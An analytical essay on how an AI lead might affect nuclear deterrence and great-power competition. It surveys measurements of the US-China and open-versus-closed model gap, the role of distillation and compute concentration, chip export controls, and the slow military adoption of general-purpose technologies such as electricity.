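The slow spread of nuclear weapons gave a few states a power that nearly all others lacked. Within that group, however, the spread reduced the advantage of being strongest. China tested its first bomb in 1964 and kept a small arsenal for decades. In 2000, only about twenty of its missiles could reach the continental United States, which had more than 10,000 warheads. An American president still had to assume that China might respond to an attack by destroying several American cities.

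A state with a working bomb still needs time to develop long-range missiles that can deliver it. China's first missiles that could reach the continental United States entered service around 1981, about 17 years after its first nuclear test. China was vulnerable for part of that time, and in 1969 Soviet officials discussed attacking its nuclear sites.

A nuclear arsenal does much more to protect a state's survival than to help it win disputes. Winter-Levy says that once both sides can retaliate, the outcome of a dispute depends less on which side is stronger and more on which side cares more and will run a greater risk of nuclear war. A weaker state usually cares more about its own territory or government than a distant rival does. Libya, which gave up its nuclear program in 2003, had no nuclear deterrent when NATO bombed it in 2011.

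Nuclear weapons complicate the idea that the world was unipolar in the 1990s. Brooks and Wohlforth call it unipolar because the United States had by far the most money and military strength. But the United States could not have conquered Russia without losses its voters would not have accepted. Winter-Levy raised the same objection to Davidson's idea that a country could dominate by outgrowing the rest.

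### Could an AI lead undo nuclear deterrence?

Winter-Levy and Nikita Lalwani, a former White House official, took up that question in a 2025 article in *Foreign Affairs* and in their 80,000 Hours interview that November. Nuclear deterrence rests on a "second strike", the ability to hit back after absorbing a nuclear attack. To take that ability away, a state leading in AI would have to destroy all of a rival's weapons at once, cut its commanders off from its forces, or shoot down whatever it launched. They think AI could help with each of these, but probably not enough.

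Submarines are the hardest weapons to find. They can hide in tens of millions of square miles of ocean, and one that escapes could carry as many as 200 warheads. AI could pick out faint signals by combining data from many sensors, but the country that owns the submarines can use decoys, add noise and protect the waters near its own coast. Missiles on trucks are more exposed because software can search satellite images much faster than people can, but cheap measures such as netting and dummy vehicles help protect them. A country can therefore protect its arsenal without having AI as good as the leader's.

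The attacker also has to be almost perfect. Suppose a rival has 100 hidden launchers and an attacker has a 99% chance of destroying each one, independently. The chance of destroying all 100 is 0.99^100, or about 37%. To be 99% sure of destroying them all, the attacker would need a success rate of 99.99% on each. In reality the failures would be linked, because a trick that hid one launcher would probably hide others. The attacker could not find out about such a trick by rehearsing, since nobody can rehearse the attack against the real targets.

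Lalwani imagines telling a president that an AI system has located every Chinese nuclear weapon with complete certainty. The president would have to believe the claim and then launch hundreds or thousands of warheads based on it.

Specialists disagree about how much of a nuclear arsenal an attack would have to destroy to be worthwhile. Most academics think that losing even a few cities would be unacceptable, so destroying 90% of an arsenal would be pointless. Such an attack on China, which has about 600 warheads, would leave about 60. The US government has long taken a different view, called damage limitation. It considers losing two cities very different from losing twenty, and it thinks that being able to limit the damage makes its threats more believable. If leaders think this way, AI that helped destroy most but not all of an arsenal could still change the nuclear balance.

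Winter-Levy and Lalwani are least confident about cyberattacks on the systems that carry orders to nuclear forces. But states have prepared for a breakdown in communications. British submarines, for example, carry sealed instructions from the prime minister in case an attack has destroyed the government.

Their argument depends on how fast AI improves compared with how fast threatened states adapt. If AI gives a state a military advantage before its rivals can protect their weapons, dangerous "windows" open. That can happen even in a gradual takeoff if governments are slow. It happened on a smaller scale between the 1960s and the 1980s, when the US Navy was sometimes good at tracking Soviet submarines, partly because the Soviet navy was slow to make them quieter and change how it used them.

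Rivals can see some advances coming. Winter-Levy points out that placing sensors across an ocean or building a huge missile defense system would take years and be visible, whereas a country could improve its analysis of intelligence it already collects without anyone noticing. Rodriguez, who interviewed him, asked what would hold back the leading state in a very fast takeoff. Winter-Levy answered that armed forces would still need time for testing and new doctrine, and that leaders would still hesitate. This is reassuring only if the leading state stays cautious until its rivals are no longer weak.

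### The case that it could

Pimpale (2026), in *An AI Capabilities Gap Can Endanger Nuclear Deterrence*, argues that cost, rather than physics, has protected nuclear arsenals. If a new missile costs $1 million and the interceptor to stop it costs $10 million, the defender must spend ten times as much as the attacker to keep up. He expects AI to cut the cost of developing and making military hardware about tenfold by the mid-2030s. In his example, the AI leader's interceptors fall to $100,000 while its rival's missiles still cost $1 million, so the leader can stop each new missile for a tenth of what the rival spent on it.

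The example depends on a much bigger fall in costs than his forecast provides. It cuts the cost of the interceptor from $10 million to $100,000, a hundredfold reduction. A tenfold reduction would bring it down to $1 million, the same as the missile, and neither side would have a cost advantage.

Pimpale's evidence for the tenfold reduction is also incomplete. He looked at the accounts of two American rocket companies, where research and administration make up roughly half to two-thirds of spending. Even if AI did all of that work for free, total costs would fall only two- to threefold. The rest of the reduction would have to come from cheaper production and parts. He may be right that there is a lot to save there. His example is an instrument that satellites use to find their orientation, which can cost over $100,000 although its components may cost only a few thousand.

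He is more persuasive about what a lagging state could do. It can build more weapons, although this gets more expensive if the leader's costs keep falling. It can try to disrupt the leader's AI projects, but only early on, since the most capable systems will eventually exist. Or it can propose a treaty, which the leader has little reason to sign.

*Superintelligence vs. The Second Strike*, an online essay, argues that slow progress, along with luck, kept Cold War missiles from leading to nuclear war. Each improvement was small enough for the other side to respond. If the United States had suddenly acquired modern long-range missiles in the mid-1950s, when the Soviet Union relied on bombers, it would have been strongly tempted to strike.

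On this view, a nuclear arsenal gives a country time, but how useful that time is depends on whether the country has its own AI. China could use its AI to strengthen its defenses and build new deterrents, so according to the essay, even an American victory in the race to AGI would probably not leave China helpless. Russia has a large arsenal but almost no AI industry, and would become economically obsolete, with little left besides its weapons. Smaller nuclear powers would be even weaker.

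North Korea's government has survived for decades beside far richer enemies, which is a reason to doubt the last step. The Soviet collapse, which the essay cites, shows that an arsenal can't save a political system from failing at home, but no foreign army took Moscow and Russia kept the weapons.

### Time to strike first

A state that expects to fall permanently behind may attack before that happens. According to Pruet and colleagues, a country that is behind has little reason to attack if AI's benefits arrive gradually, because it would lose more from a war than from being somewhat behind. But if AI is about to give its rival an abrupt and decisive advantage, it may have to choose between striking soon and accepting permanent inferiority.

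Katzke and Futerman similarly argue that if gains are gradual, other states can run their own projects and keep rough parity. If those states can see early on that one project will end in military dominance, they can interfere with it. A limited attack or sabotage might seem less dangerous to them than letting the project finish. TIME's *The Nuclear-Level Risk of Superintelligent AI* describes a proposal based on the same expectation, that rivals would threaten sabotage before they gave up power to a country on the verge of superintelligence.

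Rivals may still have a motive for a preventive attack in a slow takeoff. They have more chances to catch up peacefully, but also more time to see that they won't. Gilpin's declining leaders also had to choose whether to attack, though their rivals were catching up rather than pulling ahead. A gradual takeoff is safest when the follower is close enough to think it can keep up, and most dangerous when the follower can see the gap growing and could still close it by attacking.

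A nuclear power's belief that AI could disarm it can do damage well before any AI system has that ability. Shanahan, in *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Command and Control*, warns that AI able to find submarines reliably could erode a state's confidence that it can retaliate. A government that loses this confidence may build more warheads, let junior officers launch them, or plan to fire at the first sign of an attack, all of which make an accident more likely. Horowitz (2026) expects states that are confident they can retaliate to be less likely to use AI in their nuclear forces in ways that could speed up escalation. Kimball (2026) writes in *AI and the Nuclear Balance of Terror* that the United States, China and Russia are all upgrading their arsenals to fill what they see as gaps in deterrence.

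### What RAND's scenarios depend on

How many actors can build AGI matters more than anything else in Pavel, Ke and colleagues (2025), in *How Artificial General Intelligence Could Affect the Rise and Fall of Nations*, a RAND report based on a review of earlier work and 26 interviews. They call this the degree of "centralization" and combine it with four outcomes to make eight scenarios:

| Outcome | Several actors race closely | One actor leads |
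|---|---|---|
| The United States gains power | A coalition of democracies leads | The United States dominates, as in the 1990s |
| Its adversaries gain power | A second cold war with China | China dominates |
| Both lose power | AGI spreads to almost everyone | AI systems take control |
| Development stops | A treaty restricts AGI | China risks war rather than fall behind |

Centralization alone doesn't predict who wins, since every outcome appears in both columns. It is a better guide to how many winners there could be. The categories are also loose. For example, the scenario where AI systems take control is in the column for one actor, although a few companies build AGI in it. Pavel and his coauthors chose scenarios for their impact rather than their likelihood, and they acknowledge that political decisions can affect the degree of centralization as well as result from it.

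Some of Pavel and colleagues' scenarios differ in how far other countries lag behind the United States, though the speed of progress is not one of their two main variables. In the second cold war scenario, China and the United States end up with roughly equivalent AGI. In the scenario that resembles the 1990s, other countries create AGI more than a year after the United States and are years behind in using it. Pavel and colleagues are unsure whether leading would be that valuable, because a fast follower might get most of the benefits.

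The scenario in which AGI spreads to almost everyone has been compared to the 1960s fear that many countries would soon have the bomb. That fear did not come true, partly because nuclear material was harder to get than a design and stayed difficult to make. AGI would spread that widely only if its chips and data centers became easy to obtain, or if it no longer needed so many of them.

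## How quickly rivals match leading AI models, and who has the computing power

A rival can match a leading AI model within months, but it takes much longer to get as many chips to run it on. A trained model is a file of numbers, called weights or parameters, and anyone who has the file can copy it at almost no cost. Training and running the model require compute, meaning data centers and the chips in them, and each chip has to be manufactured.

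Anyone with enough compute can run an open-weight model, because its developer publishes the weights. The developer of a closed model keeps the weights secret and sells access over the internet. Nearly all the leading Chinese models are open-weight and the leading American ones are closed, so comparing open and closed models also roughly compares China and the United States.

### Counting the gap in months

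Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, combines results from many tests into a single index of capability. It measures how far China trails the United States by taking the best Chinese model on a given day and counting back to the last day when the best American model was no better. Between 2023 and the end of 2025, this gap averaged seven months and ranged from four to 14. The longest gap ended in May 2024, when a Chinese model first passed GPT-4, which OpenAI had released in March 2023.

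Epoch AI found that open-weight models from any country lagged closed models by an average of four months between January and May 2026, up from three months between 2023 and October 2025. Its rule favored open models, because it counted an open model as having matched an older closed one unless the closed one was clearly better. If the open model has to score higher, the 2026 lag was six months.

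The number of months a rival is behind also depends on the day it is measured. In April 2026 the Chinese company Moonshot released Kimi K2.6, which scored 151.6 on Epoch's index. Google's Gemini 3 Pro had passed that level in November 2025, so Kimi K2.6 was five months behind when it came out. A month later it was six months behind, although neither model had changed. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) describes the gap as resetting with every release cycle.

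These figures measure how long ago the leader was where the follower is now. The lead in time is how long the follower will take to reach the leader's current level, so nobody can measure it until the follower has caught up. *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?* (scaling01, 2026) estimated both in July. The best Chinese model was 4.4 to 5.3 months behind by the first measure. But if past trends continued, Chinese models would need about 11 months from April 2026 to match Mythos Preview, a model that Anthropic had announced that month and given only to selected partners. That forecast is uncertain by several months either way, and it relies on an estimated score for Mythos Preview.

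### Why private tests show a larger gap

The Chinese company DeepSeek released its V4 Pro model in April 2026, in the same week as OpenAI's GPT-5.5. On the tests that DeepSeek chose to publish, V4 Pro was about level with American models that were two months old. CAISI (2026), the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation, ran its own tests and put the lag at about eight months. Some of the scores show how both results were possible:

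| Test | Questions | GPT-5.5 | DeepSeek V4 Pro |
|---|---|---|---|
| University mathematics contest (PUMaC 2024) | Public | 96% | 96% |
| Graduate-level science (GPQA-Diamond) | Public | 96% | 90% |
| Abstract puzzles (ARC-AGI-2) | Mostly private | 79% | 46% |
| Rewriting programs in another language (PortBench) | Private | 78% | 44% |

To combine its tests, CAISI borrowed a method that examiners use to compare students who answer questions of varying difficulty. A model with ability θ solves a task of difficulty δ with probability

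p = 1 / (1 + e^−(θ − δ))

The scores are then rescaled so that every 200 extra points triple a model's odds of solving a task. GPT-5.5 scored 1,260 and DeepSeek V4 Pro scored 800, a gap that multiplies the odds by more than 12. GPT-5.5 should therefore solve about 93% of the tasks that DeepSeek V4 Pro has an even chance of solving. CAISI works for one of the two rival governments, but unlike DeepSeek, it committed to its list of tests before seeing the results.

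*How far behind are open models?*, an online analysis from mid-2026, found the same pattern across 17 tests. For each test, it compared the dates when closed and open models first reached a given score. Open models were 8 to 10 months behind on private tests and 4 to 6 months behind on public ones.

The most likely reason is that developers train their models on tasks like those in the public tests, and sometimes on the test questions themselves. The private figure may be somewhat too high, because testers often run Chinese models through outside hosting companies, which can make them perform slightly worse, and because OpenAI has had access to most of the problems in one of the private mathematics tests. But the private figures are probably the better guide to what the models can do in practice, since customers' work, which no developer has seen beforehand, resembles a private test more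 than a public one.

Public indexes can disagree about how far a model trails the leaders. scaling01 calculated that Moonshot's Kimi K3, released in July 2026, was about a month and a half behind the leading models on the Artificial Analysis index and about five months behind on Epoch's. The Artificial Analysis index gives more than half its weight to agent tasks and short programming tasks. In June, Dborin (2026) drew a line through that index's scores and projected that the gap would close on the date in his title, *A Frontier Open Source LLM Will Be Released On 3rd December 2026*. He did not believe the projection, because the average lag across 18 tests had stayed flat at just under five months.

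ChinaTechNews' *China narrows the AI gap with the US to a record-low 6%* (2026) cites Bloomberg Intelligence figures showing a gap of 6% in June, down from 9% in May and 10 to 15% over the previous year. China Daily's *China narrowing AI gap with US* (2026) put the gap at around 3% by October. These percentages are differences in test scores, which shrink when tests get too easy to separate the best models. DeepSeek V4 Pro equaled GPT-5.5 in the mathematics contest but was 34 percentage points behind it at rewriting programs.

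### Hacking ability and the newest models

Governments pay particular attention to how well models can break into computer systems. *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, a July 2026 report from Britain's AI Security Institute, puts the lag of open models at four to seven months, down from six to ten through most of 2025. The four-month figure comes from short, specific tasks, and the seven-month figure from a simulated attack on a company's network that would take a human expert about 20 hours.

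Those open models had caught up with closed ones from before April 2026, when Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 made some of the largest jumps in hacking ability that AISI had ever recorded. Kimi K3 did not close the resulting gap. UK AISI / CAISI (2026) tested it on 41 flaws in the software that runs web pages in the Chrome browser. The best American models took full control of the target in 20 cases on average, and Kimi K3 in none. In the simulated network attack, Kimi K3 completed an average of 17 of the 32 steps, compared with 28.5 for the best American models. In October, Barry measured the lag for GLM-5.3, a newer model from the Chinese company Z.ai, in *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*.

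The latest general figure for the lag is much smaller. On December 3, 2026, Raschka (2026) reported in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* that Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro was 93 days behind the leading closed models. Amazon's Ergo, the best American open-weight model, was 177 days behind. Willison notes that Kimi K3.1 Pro scored 55 on the Artificial Analysis index, behind only Claude Opus 5.5 at 58. Yet six days before Raschka's report, Ahmed (2026) had warned in *Beijing's AI ambitions are under threat* that Chinese models might fall up to nine months behind.

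| Who measured | What | When | Lag in months |
|---|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI | Chinese models, general index | 2023–2025 | 7 on average |
| Epoch AI | Open models, general index | January–May 2026 | 4 (6 by the stricter rule) |
| CAISI | DeepSeek V4 Pro, public and private tests | April 2026 | 8 |
| *How far behind are open models?* | Open models, private tests | Mid-2026 | 8–10 |
| AISI | Open models, hacking | July 2026 | 4–7 |
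| Barry | Open models, hacking | October 2026 | 6–7 |
| Raschka | Best open model | December 2026 | 3 |

### Models that outsiders cannot test

All these comparisons leave out unreleased models. Anthropic's employees could use Mythos Preview from February 24, 2026, six weeks before the company announced it. Fable 5, which scaling01 thinks is a smaller model distilled from Mythos Preview, came out in June. So Anthropic had this level of capability at least three and a half months before its ordinary customers did.

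Only part of the delay between finishing a model and releasing it counts toward the American lead, because Chinese companies have a delay too. But scaling01 expects the American delay to be longer, since American companies test more thoroughly for safety and hold back models that are good at hacking. If it is one or two months longer, a measured gap of five months would actually be six or seven. An unreleased model can matter a great deal if its owner uses it to design the next one.

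Holding a model back also keeps rivals from learning from its answers. Abdullahi reports in *China’s Z.ai Claims GLM-5.3 Rivals Top US Models in Coding, Cybersecurity* that Z.ai delayed publishing GLM-5.3's weights for a different reason, to finish safety work. As AISI points out, publication is irreversible. The maker cannot recall the copies, and anyone can strip out their safeguards.

### How rivals catch up

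Researchers publish many of their ideas. Google described the transformer, the design behind nearly all current language models, in an open paper in 2017. American companies have since become more secretive, but rivals can still learn from their announcements, as Davidson noted about OpenAI's o1. OpenAI released a preview of o1 in September 2024, and 4.3 months later DeepSeek released R1, which matched the preview on several tests. DeepSeek also published its method.

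People who change jobs take with them knowledge that was never written down and so can't be stolen in a file. Former OpenAI employees founded Anthropic. Moonshot's founder, Yang Zhilin, earned his doctorate in the United States. In 2025, the Chinese company Tencent hired the researcher Yao Shunyu from OpenAI.

Open weights let a rival adapt a finished model but don't show how to build the next one. Mozilla looked at 16 notable open releases and found that none included the full recipe for the training data. The weights are still enough for most users, and they are cheap to use. On hacking tasks that Claude Opus 4.5 and DeepSeek V4 Pro could both solve reliably, AISI found that Claude cost $12.50 per task and DeepSeek cost 28 cents.

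The most disputed channel is distillation, which means training a model on the outputs of a stronger one. A developer sends the stronger model many questions and trains its own model to produce similar answers. The developer can also have the stronger model grade the weaker model's work. This requires only an account with the stronger model's owner, or thousands of accounts if the owner tries to block the developer. In February 2026 Anthropic accused DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax of using about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to collect more than 16 million exchanges with Claude.

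On September 8, 2026, three US security agencies accused six Chinese companies, including DeepSeek, Moonshot and Alibaba, of "industrial-scale" distillation ("US intelligence advisory names six Chinese AI firms", The Next Web, September 2026). In a joint report in November, the House Homeland Security Committee (2026) found that much of China's apparent progress rests on capabilities extracted from American models. The committee also said that American firms help supply the data Chinese companies train on.

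Chinese officials reportedly defended distillation as a standard technique in talks with the United States in July. Companies everywhere do use it to make smaller versions of their own models, and it is not in itself illegal. But OpenAI's and Anthropic's terms restrict customers' use of it to build competing models. Reuters quoted an unnamed American official who called distillation the main reason for the narrower gap ("China taps US AI models to train home-grown rivals", November 2026). Two people familiar with Chinese developers told Reuters that it was one of several factors.

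The second view fits the evidence better. Distillation helps a follower approach a model that is already on sale, but it doesn't explain Chinese advances in making models cheap to run. Interconnects' *Kimi K3* credits Moonshot with competent work on data, algorithms and model design, using far fewer resources than its American competitors. scaling01 noticed that Chinese scores began to rise faster than American ones between August and October 2025 and considered whether large-scale distillation had started then, but thought this was weak evidence. A better test will come if American companies manage to block distillation. If it was the main cause of Chinese progress, the gap should then widen over the next few generations of models.

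### Compute is much more concentrated

No comparable shortcut exists for chips. *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (Pilz, Sanders and colleagues, 2025) covers 500 large AI computing clusters. In early 2025 the United States had about 75% of their total performance, China about 15%, and all other countries about 10%. These shares are approximate, because the clusters covered only an estimated 10 to 20% of the world total and China may disclose less than the United States. Private companies owned about 80% of the computing power in the data, up from 40% in 2019.

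The computing power of the AI chips sold each quarter has grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024, Epoch AI estimates in "New global AI computing capacity is doubling every 9 months" (October 2026). At that rate, chips sold in the latest 12 months make up roughly 60% of all the AI computing power ever sold. A country that could not buy chips for one year would therefore miss out on more computing power than it could have bought in all previous years combined.

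A few American companies buy most of the computing power. According to "Fears over $828 billion AI capex spending spree" (Fortune, October 2026), Amazon plans about $220 billion of capital spending in 2026, Alphabet up to $205 billion, Microsoft about $170 billion and Meta up to $145 billion. The four spent about $410 billion in 2025. In February 2025 the Chinese company Alibaba promised to spend at least 380 billion yuan (about $53 billion) over three years, and later said it would spend more. The American figures include things other than AI, such as Amazon's warehouses, but that cannot explain a difference this large.

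All these buyers depend on a handful of suppliers. Nvidia designs most of the chips, and Google and Amazon also design their own. The Taiwanese company TSMC manufactures nearly all of them. SK Hynix and Samsung in South Korea and Micron in the United States make almost all of the fast memory these chips use. Only the Dutch company ASML makes the machines that print the finest circuits, and the Dutch government has never let it sell those machines to China. Huawei, the leading Chinese designer of AI chips, relies mainly on the Chinese manufacturer SMIC, which has to use an older kind of machine and gets fewer working chips from each silicon wafer.

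The American lead thus comes partly from better access to other countries' factories. TSMC has begun making advanced chips in Arizona, but most of its production is still in Taiwan, within range of Chinese missiles. A war there would cut off chip supplies to the United States as well as China.

### An equal model on fewer chips

Suppose two countries have the same model. The leader has a million chips and the follower has 200,000, the same five-to-one ratio as in the 2025 data. Each copy of the model needs ten chips. Both countries use 60% of their chips to run copies and 40% for research.

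| | Leader | Follower |
|---|---|---|
| Copies running at once | 60,000 | 12,000 |
| Month-long experiments on 2,000 chips each | 200 at a time | 40 at a time |
| Training a successor that needs 1.2 million chip-months, on all the research chips | 3 months | 15 months |

If each copy does the work of one engineer, the leader has the equivalent of 48,000 more engineers than the follower, even though their models are identical. The follower can train a successor in six months if it uses all its chips, but it can't run any copies during that time. If its chips are also half as fast, it can run only half as many copies, and training the successor takes a year.

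Real followers have done better than the last row suggests, because they don't need as much computation as the leader used to reach the same level. In Epoch's data, Moonshot's Kimi K2.5 of January 2026 scored slightly higher than xAI's Grok 4 of July 2025. Epoch estimates that Grok 4 took 5 × 10^26 calculations to train and Kimi K2.5 took 5.8 × 10^24, or about one-86th as many. OpenAI's GPT-5, which scored a little higher than both, took perhaps 11 times as many as Kimi K2.5. Epoch labels the American figures speculative, but only very large errors would remove the difference.

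A shortage of chips has therefore done little to stop rivals from matching last year's models, but it is a bigger obstacle to running them for hundreds of millions of people or trying many new ideas at once. The American total also overstates what any one American project can use, because competing companies own the chips and use many of them to serve customers.

### Attempts to slow the spread

The United States began restricting sales of advanced AI chips to China in October 2022. Nvidia responded with versions that stayed just under the limits, and in October 2023 the government banned those too. In December 2024 it restricted sales of fast memory to China as well. A rule President Biden issued in January 2025 would have limited chip sales to most of the world, but the Trump administration scrapped it that May before it took effect.

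The Trump administration has changed its policy on selling AI chips to China several times. In April 2025 it blocked sales of the H20, a weaker chip that Nvidia had designed for China, and a few months later it allowed them in return for 15% of the revenue. In December 2025 Trump said Nvidia could sell China the much more powerful H200 if the government received 25%, and in January 2026 officials began to consider export applications case by case. China's government, which wants its companies to buy Chinese chips, discouraged some of the purchases.

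The controls are also incomplete. CNAS estimated that smugglers took between 10,000 and several hundred thousand AI chips into China in 2024, and Chinese companies can rent chips in other countries' data centers. Still, DeepSeek's founder, Liang Wenfeng, said in 2024 that his company's problem was the chip ban, not money. Ahmed forecasts a nine-month gap because of the controls, the immaturity of Chinese chips and a crackdown on distillation. Bloomberg Intelligence observed that Chinese companies have learned to do more with less compute, so the controls may have encouraged the efficiency that now makes Chinese models attractive abroad.

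Governments have done less about the models themselves. A voluntary White House framework provides for reviewing some closed models for hacking risks but does not cover open ones, according to The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t*. Mozilla reports that Washington debated a ban on open weights in the summer of 2026 and decided against it. A ban would have done little to stop Chinese companies from publishing their weights. The House committee instead wants the United States to build an open-weight competitor, because Chinese models are already widely used across the American economy.

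On October 16, 2026, China's commerce ministry proposed its own export controls on 23 AI technologies, including some that involve models, agents and computing clusters. "Beijing seeks tighter grip on AI exports amid US rivalry" (AsiaOne, October 2026) reports that the draft covers running restricted models on computers abroad but not foreigners' use of them through websites and apps. It exempts technology already public and offers simpler licensing for open-source exports. The ministry said most AI technology would remain freely exportable. "MOFCOM's New Rules and the Future of Chinese AI" (ChinaTalk, October 2026) reports that companies must register exports of the listed technologies in advance until the final list takes effect.

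A government can encourage companies to give away good models while keeping the power to hold back the best, so the draft can be consistent with the House committee's view that China publishes weights as a strategy to make other countries dependent on it. If China did hold back its best models, the countries hurt most would be those that have no leading models of their own and now get nearly the best ones free from China.

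### Is the lead shrinking?

The top models' lead over their rivals fell sharply in 2024 and has since fluctuated between about one and a half and ten months, depending on the test. *How far behind are open models?* dates the smallest gap to DeepSeek R1 in January 2025 and finds that it had grown by mid-2026. AISI found that the gap in hacking shrank in the year to July 2026, but Barry's figure for October is near the top of AISI's range. Together, these results suggest a steady lead more than a narrowing one. Kimi K3.1 Pro may change that if it does as well on private tests as on public ones.

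The lead in capability has narrowed somewhat on Epoch AI's general index. The best American model was almost nine points ahead of the best Chinese one in December 2025. Open models were eight points behind on average in the first five months of 2026, and Mozilla put the difference at five points on September 1. These figures cover only released models, and most of the tests are public. A lag of the same length also means a larger gap in capability than it used to. Epoch finds that the frontier has advanced by 14 points a year since reasoning models appeared in September 2024, compared with 6 points a year for models that don't reason at length. Four months of progress is nearly five points at the faster rate and two at the slower.

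The American lead in computing power is large and probably widening. The four biggest American spenders plan to invest about 80% more in 2026 than in 2025, while China can't freely buy the best chips or make them in comparable numbers. Nobody has published country shares recent enough to confirm that the lead is widening, and China could narrow the gap if SMIC's output grows quickly or the United States approves large chip sales. But Chinese companies would have to more than double their computing power every year just to keep their present share.

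## Turning AI into military strength

Good models and plentiful chips don't strengthen an army until it uses them. *Engines of Power* (Ding and Dafoe, 2021) argues that a general-purpose technology brings most of its military benefits slowly and through wide use. Ding's later book on economic leadership is based on the same idea.

They expected such a technology to improve many military activities, from accounting to code-breaking, instead of producing one decisive weapon. It would also make factories more productive, so a country could build more weapons of every kind. Both effects would take decades, because armed forces have to train people, reorganize and wait for related inventions.

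Most of the money and engineers behind a general-purpose technology are in the civilian economy. Ding and Dafoe therefore predicted that such a technology would favor armed forces that can draw on a strong civilian industry. Drezner and Horowitz had suggested that commercial AI might instead help weaker armed forces, because private companies would spread it to them quickly.

### Electricity goes to war

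Ding and Dafoe tested their theory on electricity. The French used searchlights against the Prussians besieging Paris in 1870–71, when the first practical dynamos were just appearing. Navies later fired their guns electrically, so that one officer could fire them all at once. In 1904 the Russians jammed Japanese radio signals, in the first demonstration of electronic warfare. Most of these uses took a long time to become standard:

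| Use of electricity | First introduced | In wide use |
|---|---|---|
| Electric firing of guns, British navy | Early 1870s | 1914 |
| Radio, British navy | 1900 | 1914 |
| Radio in military aircraft | 1916–18 | 1938 (Germany) |

The US Navy could have used radio from 1899 but took about fifteen years to adopt it fully, partly because senior officers thought it threatened their authority at sea. Experts also misjudged which technologies would matter. Many expected electric death rays, while Bradley Fiske, who led efforts to electrify the US Navy, wrote in 1904 that radio had "no military usefulness whatever".

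The effect on factories was just as large. Electric motors provided less than 5% of the power in American manufacturing in 1899 and 55% in 1919. Britain had 154 military aircraft when the First World War began, and four years later its factories were making 30,000 a year. The British army also needed more electricians. In 1942 it formed a corps to maintain electrical and mechanical equipment, and by May 1945 the corps had 158,000 members.

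Ding and Dafoe compared Britain with Russia to test whether civilian industry was the decisive factor. At Tannenberg in 1914, one of the two main Russian armies had 25 telephones and a few Morse machines. The Russians lacked the equipment and training to encrypt their radio messages, so the Germans could read their marching orders, and captured 100,000 men. The Russian military had tried hard to promote electricity by paying for research and training scientists, and its electric mines were good. But the country had no leading electrical companies and depended on imported parts, which the war cut off.

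Ding and Dafoe also looked at submarines, which had almost no civilian uses, to test whether Russia was backward in everything. Russia had 18 submarines before the war, and the best were as good as any abroad. That makes general backwardness a less likely explanation, but the test is weak because those submarines depended on German engines.

Germany is a bigger problem for the theory, because it had a larger electrical industry than Britain in 1914 but lost the contest to intercept and decode naval radio messages. Britain won partly because the Russian navy recovered a codebook from a wrecked German cruiser and shared it. A strong industry seems to help, but when both sides have one, luck and organization can matter more.

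Ding and Dafoe calculated that if AI followed electricity's timetable, starting from the deep learning advances of the early 2010s, it might not have its full military effect until the 2050s. They acknowledged that adoption may be getting faster. Even on a long timetable, AI could give a military an early advantage. Radio intelligence, which relied on electricity, contributed greatly to defeating Germany's submarines in the First World War, long before armed forces had finished electrifying.

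### The obstacles in Washington and Beijing

The US Department of War (2026), formerly the Defense Department, adopted a strategy in January to become an "AI-first" force. Most of the evidence about its progress comes from the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits the government for Congress.

China publishes no such audits, but its military does publish requests for bids. *China's Military AI Wish List* (Probasco, Bresnick and McFaul, 2026), a report from Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), examined more than 9,000 requests related to AI from 2023 and 2024. One was for a system that could control more than 80 aircraft at once over distances of more than 200 miles. The requests don't show whether the military got anything that worked. Comparisons with the United States can make China look better than it is, because American failures are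 public and Chinese ones are mostly secret.

The United States has two decades of combat data, but its military offices often withhold data from one another. In May 2021 the Pentagon told them to publish catalogs of what they had. It had to repeat the order in January 2026, with a 30-day deadline, and anyone who refuses a request from its central AI office must now justify the refusal within a week. China has not fought a major war since 1979, and NBR's *AI and the PLA's New Revolution in Military Affairs* reports that a lack of talent and trustworthy data is holding back its work on AI for battlefield command. Better simulations could produce some of that data and train troops who have never fought.

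Secret networks add a further delay because someone has to approve each model and install it. The American strategy calls for the newest models to reach the armed forces within 30 days of their public release. Open weights make it easier to run a model on an isolated network. According to ChinaTechNews' *China's Military Uses AI for Cyber Drills, US Report Raises Concerns* (2026), the Chinese military has explored running DeepSeek, Qwen and other Chinese models on such networks to write software and run AI agents.

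China appears to buy military AI faster than the United States. Many of its requests gave suppliers only three to six months to deliver, and most had small budgets, which suggests the military was experimenting. GAO's *Artificial Intelligence Acquisitions* (2026) reports that officials at all five American agencies it studied found traditional purchasing too slow for AI. At the Department of Veterans Affairs, awarding a contract could take two years. Price can also be an obstacle. The US Army refused a supplier's offer to license targeting software for a new infantry vehicle at about $300,000 per vehicle per year, which would have cost more than $500 million a year in total.

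These delays can cancel a lead in models. Suppose an American unit chooses the world's best model but takes two years to buy it, while a Chinese unit chooses one eight months behind the best and gets it in six months. On delivery, the American unit's model is 24 months behind the frontier and the Chinese unit's is 14 months behind. In practice, however, many American agencies buy AI as a continuing service, which lets the supplier update it.

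China's purchasing also has weaknesses. Many of its requests exclude companies less than three years old. In *Research*, a set of summaries of his papers, Ding finds that China lags well behind the United States in sharing technology, facilities and staff between civilian and military industry. He disputes the common view that China is better at combining the two.

The American military is trying to adopt AI faster with fewer people to check the results. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth wrote in the strategy that the "risks of not moving fast enough outweigh the risks of imperfect alignment". EconoTimes' *GAO Finds Uneven Oversight Across 10 Pentagon AI Use Cases* (2026) reports that the office responsible for making military AI trustworthy had filled three of its ten posts by February. The Government Accountability Office found that staff cuts since May 2025 have also limited what the Pentagon's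 independent weapons-testing office can examine. The Pentagon cut about 78,000 civilian jobs in 2025, roughly a tenth of the total, according to Air Force Times' *Pentagon failed to assess impact of cuts to civilian workforce, watchdog finds*.

Less testing gets software to troops sooner but may make them less willing to rely on it. GAO's October 2026 audit, *Artificial Intelligence*, notes that the department had justified its safety program as a way to overcome hesitation and speed adoption. Ding has traced several military accidents to software that contractors developed with too little input from its users. In one of them, the American cruiser Vincennes shot down an Iranian airliner in 1988.

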